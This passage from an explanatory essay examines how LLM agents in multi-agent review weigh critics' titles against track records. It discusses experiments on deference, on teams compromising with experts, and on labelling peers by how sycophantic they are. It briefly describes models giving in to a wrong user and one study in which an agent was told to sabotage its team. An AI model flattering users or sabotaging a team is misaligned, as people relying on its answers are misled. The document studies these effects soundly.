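The loss depends on how many questions each reviewer handles and how often each is right. If A reviewed only a third of the questions, following everyone would be no better than ignoring everyone, and knowing the source would help most, by about 6.7 points. If B were right 75% of the time, the author should follow both reviewers anyway, so knowing who objected wouldn't help.

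The author in this example is also unusually unable to check the critique. An agent that can count fence posts doesn't need to know how often its critic has been right. The critic's record is more useful when the agent can't check a claim, such as that the fence is only 27 metres long.

### Track record against professional status

Whether real models would use a name well or badly depends on whether they respond to evidence of reliability or to a title. Batra and colleagues varied the two separately. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier response, and one peer's response favouring another answer. The prompt also briefly described the peer as a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

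The researchers combined the two statuses with the three records to make six descriptions of equal token length, and added a seventh version with no description. They also varied the quality of the peer's argument and which option the peer defended. They measured the model's preference before it could write any reasoning. The table gives the change in the log-odds of the peer's answer, in logits.

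| Model | Poor record to strong record | Ordinary person to professor | Professor with a poor record, compared with no description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.560 | 0.077 | −0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.876 | 0.011 | −0.985 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.905 | 0.793 | −0.966 |

If a model gave the peer's answer a 20% chance, the better record would raise that to 30% on Qwen, 38% on Llama and 63% on Gemma. The professorship would raise it to 21% on Qwen and 36% on Gemma, and leave it at 20% on Llama. This comparison favored status, because both prompts used to measure the professorship's effect left the record unknown, so there was no competing evidence.

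The first two columns come from copying the model's internal state at the last layer from one prompt into another that differed only in the description. This should have nearly the same effect as changing the description itself. On Qwen, the directly measured effect of the title was about 0.11 logits, slightly more than the 0.077 in the table but still small.

A record could also have more influence simply because it changes the internal state more than status does. When Batra and colleagues rescaled the two changes to the same size, the record still had about four times the effect of status on Qwen and 14 times on Llama, although the interval for Llama ran from 7 to 70. On Gemma, the ratio was only about 1.4.

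On all three models, the professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Among peers with poor records, being a professor made no detectable difference on Qwen and reduced the peer's influence on the other two. On Llama, it lowered the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by about a third.

These models therefore seem closer to the author who follows A than to the one who trusts B's title, at least when the prompt states a record. It is harder to tell whether they respond strongly enough. For an author who knows that A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, the same message should leave the odds six times as high when it comes from A, a difference of 1.79 logits. Gemma's response to the record is about that large, Llama's is about half that, and Qwen's is less than a third. But "strong" and "poor" are vague, and a reader could take them to mean a smaller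 gap than the one between A and B.

Titles can still matter a great deal in other prompts. Hu and Qu's expert panel and Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" did, but neither prompt included a track record that could contradict the title. Batra and colleagues tested only three models, each with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and they stated the track records in the prompt rather than measuring them. A model that responds to an accurate track record will probably respond to a false one too.

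### A doctor who knew no more than the assistant

Choi and colleagues looked for this loss in their own debates. They used Qwen-7B agents with mixed personas on the medical questions, and compared Conformity towards a peer given the Doctor persona with Conformity towards a peer given the general Assistant persona.

| Peer's persona | Labels shown | Labels hidden | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
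| Doctor | 52.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Assistant | 64.3% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymization reduced conformity uniformly and didn't meaningfully impair the use of experts in this set-up. But both personas scored about 80% when they answered alone, so the doctor had no extra expertise for the other agents to use. They acknowledge this and leave testing larger gaps in expertise to future work.

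The identical 33.3% falls are also less informative than they look. The published rates fit counts as small as 12 out of 23 before anonymization and 8 after for the Doctor, and 9 out of 14 before and 6 after for the Assistant, though multiples of these counts would fit too. With the smallest counts, one more switch to the Doctor after anonymization would have made its fall 25%.

The agents may not have known which peer was the doctor. The persona was in that peer's system prompt, and the standard debate prompt labels its answer only "Agent Opinion 1". Unless the researchers changed the prompt for this test, the other agents could identify the doctor only if it mentioned its profession. The experiment would then show how agents respond to two styles of answer, not whether they defer to a doctor.

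Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful, especially when it reflects real differences in expertise. They hide it because it also encourages over-trust and deference to authority, which are hard to separate from the quality of an argument. They write that they aim to separate identity's influence from that of reasoning, so that a developer can control or remove it when necessary. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it leaves open how a developer should preserve the useful part of identity's influence.

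### Teams that underuse their experts

Experiments with real differences in ability suggest that telling agents who the expert is doesn't guarantee they will follow that expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. Some tasks came from research on human groups, including two in which the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness, one after a crash landing on the Moon and the other after a yacht fire.

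In one version of these tasks, a single agent, the expert, received the official experts' reasoning. On the Moon task, the team's ranking error was 79% higher than the expert agent's own error when nobody knew which agent was the expert, and 82% higher when everybody did. On the yacht task, the figures were 56% and 59%. Identifying the expert made no measurable difference on either task.

The transcripts suggest that compromising with the expert is the reason. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained why it wouldn't move a heating unit up the list, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that made more of these compromises tended to do worse relative to their expert on the Moon task (a correlation of 0.55) and on a third task, choosing a student president (0.69). The correlation on the yacht task wasn't significant.

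Naming the expert did help on ordinary benchmarks. The teams in these tests combined different models, and the "expert" was whichever model did best on each problem.

| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
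| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Applying Pappu and colleagues' calculation to teams that were told who the expert was gives a loss of 24% of the achievable performance on Humanity's Last Exam and between 4% and 7% on the other benchmarks. These teams also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The paper's abstract says that teams lose up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but Pappu and colleagues calculated that figure from teams on Humanity's Last Exam that had not been told.

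Each benchmark had only 100 problems, so the individual gains of 7 to 12 points are uncertain, but four gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the prompts that named the expert, which the researchers optimized with an automatic tool.

The benchmark teams also had better information than any track record could provide. The researchers chose the expert for each problem after seeing which models did best on it, so whenever any model had the right answer, the expert did too. A track record shows only which models are usually right. The gains are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much naming a source can help than to what teams would gain from a real track record.

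The type of answer may explain why naming the expert helped on benchmarks but not in the survival tasks. Agents can compromise on where to rank a heating unit, but not between two options in a multiple-choice question. An objection to a single answer is more like the multiple-choice case, which is mildly encouraging for using records in review.

Compromise also had a benefit. When one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, performance fell very little. Giving every member a similar weight wastes a good critic's knowledge but limits the damage from a bad one, and hiding the source has much the same effect.

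### Ranking peers by sycophancy

A ranking of peers can be useful even if it doesn't list their accuracy. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told agents how readily each of their peers gives in to a user. Six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed multiple-choice questions on which a user had endorsed a wrong option. Each model said whether the user was right, then read its peers' verdicts and could change its own over several rounds.

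The simplest ranking took three steps:

1. Each model answered a separate set of questions with no user opinion in the prompt.
2. It judged a user's wrong answer to the same questions.
3. The researchers took the questions on which the model's own answer had differed from the user's, and counted how often it nevertheless agreed with the user.

They turned these scores into four labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed each agent its peers' labels during the discussion. The final majority's accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher than in discussions without labels. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points, while Qwen-7B's gain was not statistically significant. Without the labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on, but with them it rose and then levelled off.

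The user was wrong every time, so disagreeing was always correct. A prompt full of the word "sycophantic" might make agents more willing to contradict the user, whatever they learn about particular peers. Kasprova and colleagues controlled for this by assigning the same labels at random, and they report that the real scores did better. But the 10.5 points are relative to having no labels, so they may include some of this general effect. Since the user was never right, the experiment also can't show whether the labels would make agents reject good corrections.

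Kasprova and colleagues used an answer key to make sure that the user was wrong, although they present it as an advantage that their scores need no correct answers. The formula compares only the model's answer with the user's, so if users were sometimes right, a model would receive the same penalty for giving in to a good correction as for giving in to a bad one.

In this task, a model that agrees with the user is wrong, so a sycophancy score is close to an accuracy record for the same kind of question. The result is fairly direct evidence that agents can use information about their peers' reliability. It doesn't show that a sycophancy score would help in a debate without a user, where a peer may be stubborn and wrong.

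### Showing the record without the name

An orchestrator could remove a critic's name, title and claims of authorship but still show the critic's measured record. In the fence example, the author would read the argument for ten posts under the heading "Comment", with a note that 18 of the critic's last 46 objections were right.

The experiments above support parts of this scheme but don't test it as a whole. Batra and colleagues showed that a stated record can outweigh a title, but labelling text as the model's own also changed the text's influence in the same study. The hope is that the record would keep its effect without the authorship labels.

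A direct test would use reviewers whose accuracy differs, and would separately vary whether the agent sees who wrote a critique and whether it sees that reviewer's track record. The agent's overall willingness to switch wouldn't be enough to judge the result, because a useful track record should make it accept more objections from the more accurate reviewer and fewer from the less accurate one.

A record of B's overall accuracy can mislead the author. If the author reads that B is right 60% of the time, it may follow B's objections, although only 39% of them are right. The record should cover disputes, because those are the cases the author has to decide. With more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong, so the record should also state how often the author was right.

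A record of disputes also needs a lot of data. After 100 reviews, B's 18 right objections out of 46 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%, so the orchestrator can't yet be confident that B's objections do more harm than good. If the orchestrator showed only the percentage, the author couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

The orchestrator's log records who objected and what happened next, but somebody still has to determine who was right. The simplest way to do this is to use test questions with known answers, provided they resemble the real work. In programming, a test suite can settle some disputes later.

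Agreement among agents is a poor substitute, especially after they have talked. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent votes three agents were worth from the correlation ρ between their successes and failures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

This measure counts three agents as three votes when their errors are independent and as one vote when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, the three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 votes. Agents that had reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds counted as 1.70 to 2.10. If the orchestrator counted agreement after the debate, a critic that simply joined the majority would have an excellent record.

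In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) study simulated discussions of politics and city planning, which have no right answers. The agents represent different perspectives and should have an equal say. One of the study's measures treats a concentration of influence in a few agents as a failure. Nothing is lost by hiding reliability in these debates, because no perspective has an accuracy record. Applied to the two reviewers, however, the same measure would penalize an author that sensibly listened to A and ignored B.

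A critic's record can become outdated because the author has changed. Suppose a developer replaces the author with a model that is right 90% of the time and leaves critic A unchanged.

| Author's accuracy | A's objections that are right | B's objections that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 70% | 79% | 39% |
| 90% | 50% | 14% |

A's old record of 79% would now lead the better author to trust objections that are no more reliable than its own answers. The orchestrator should therefore restart the record whenever it replaces the author or the critic, but building a new one takes many disputes.

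Records also depend on the subject. Pappu and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes solve problems that stronger ones fail, so a single overall figure can lead an agent to trust the wrong critic. Separate records for each subject would be more relevant, but each would rest on fewer cases. A tendency to agree with users may carry over more easily from one subject to another. When Kasprova and colleagues reused their original scores on 15 new subjects, they saw a similar improvement. More elaborate scores that took earlier group discussions into account did no better than the simple ones.

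A reliability record can identify a critic if every critic has its own exact percentage. An agent that keeps its history could learn to recognize "the 79% reviewer" across tasks and connect it with anything else it has read about that reviewer. The risk is lower if each task starts with a fresh prompt, because the agent then has no history to match the number against.

Broad bands such as "usually right in disputes" and "usually wrong in disputes" reveal less, but with only two reviewers in different bands, each band still identifies one of them. This matters little if the agent learns only that it is reading the same critic as before, but it matters more if the record reveals authorship. In a self-review, for instance, identical figures for the draft and the critique would suggest that one model had written both. The orchestrator could omit the record for self-reviews, but it would also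 have to omit it for some other critiques, or the missing record would identify the self-reviews.

**Keeping the record out of the prompt.** The orchestrator could also use the record to filter objections, forwarding A's and withholding B's. In the two-reviewer example, an author that followed everything it received would then reach 80% without any information about either reviewer. This avoids re-identification and the risk that the author underuses the record. Unlike withholding messages in which a detector has found an error, it doesn't require judging each objection.

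Withholding B's objections removes its 18 right ones along with its 28 wrong ones. The author in the example couldn't have told them apart anyway, but an author that can check arguments could have kept some of those 18 corrections. Withholding B's objections therefore makes more sense for claims the author can't verify than for claims it can, such as a count of fence posts.
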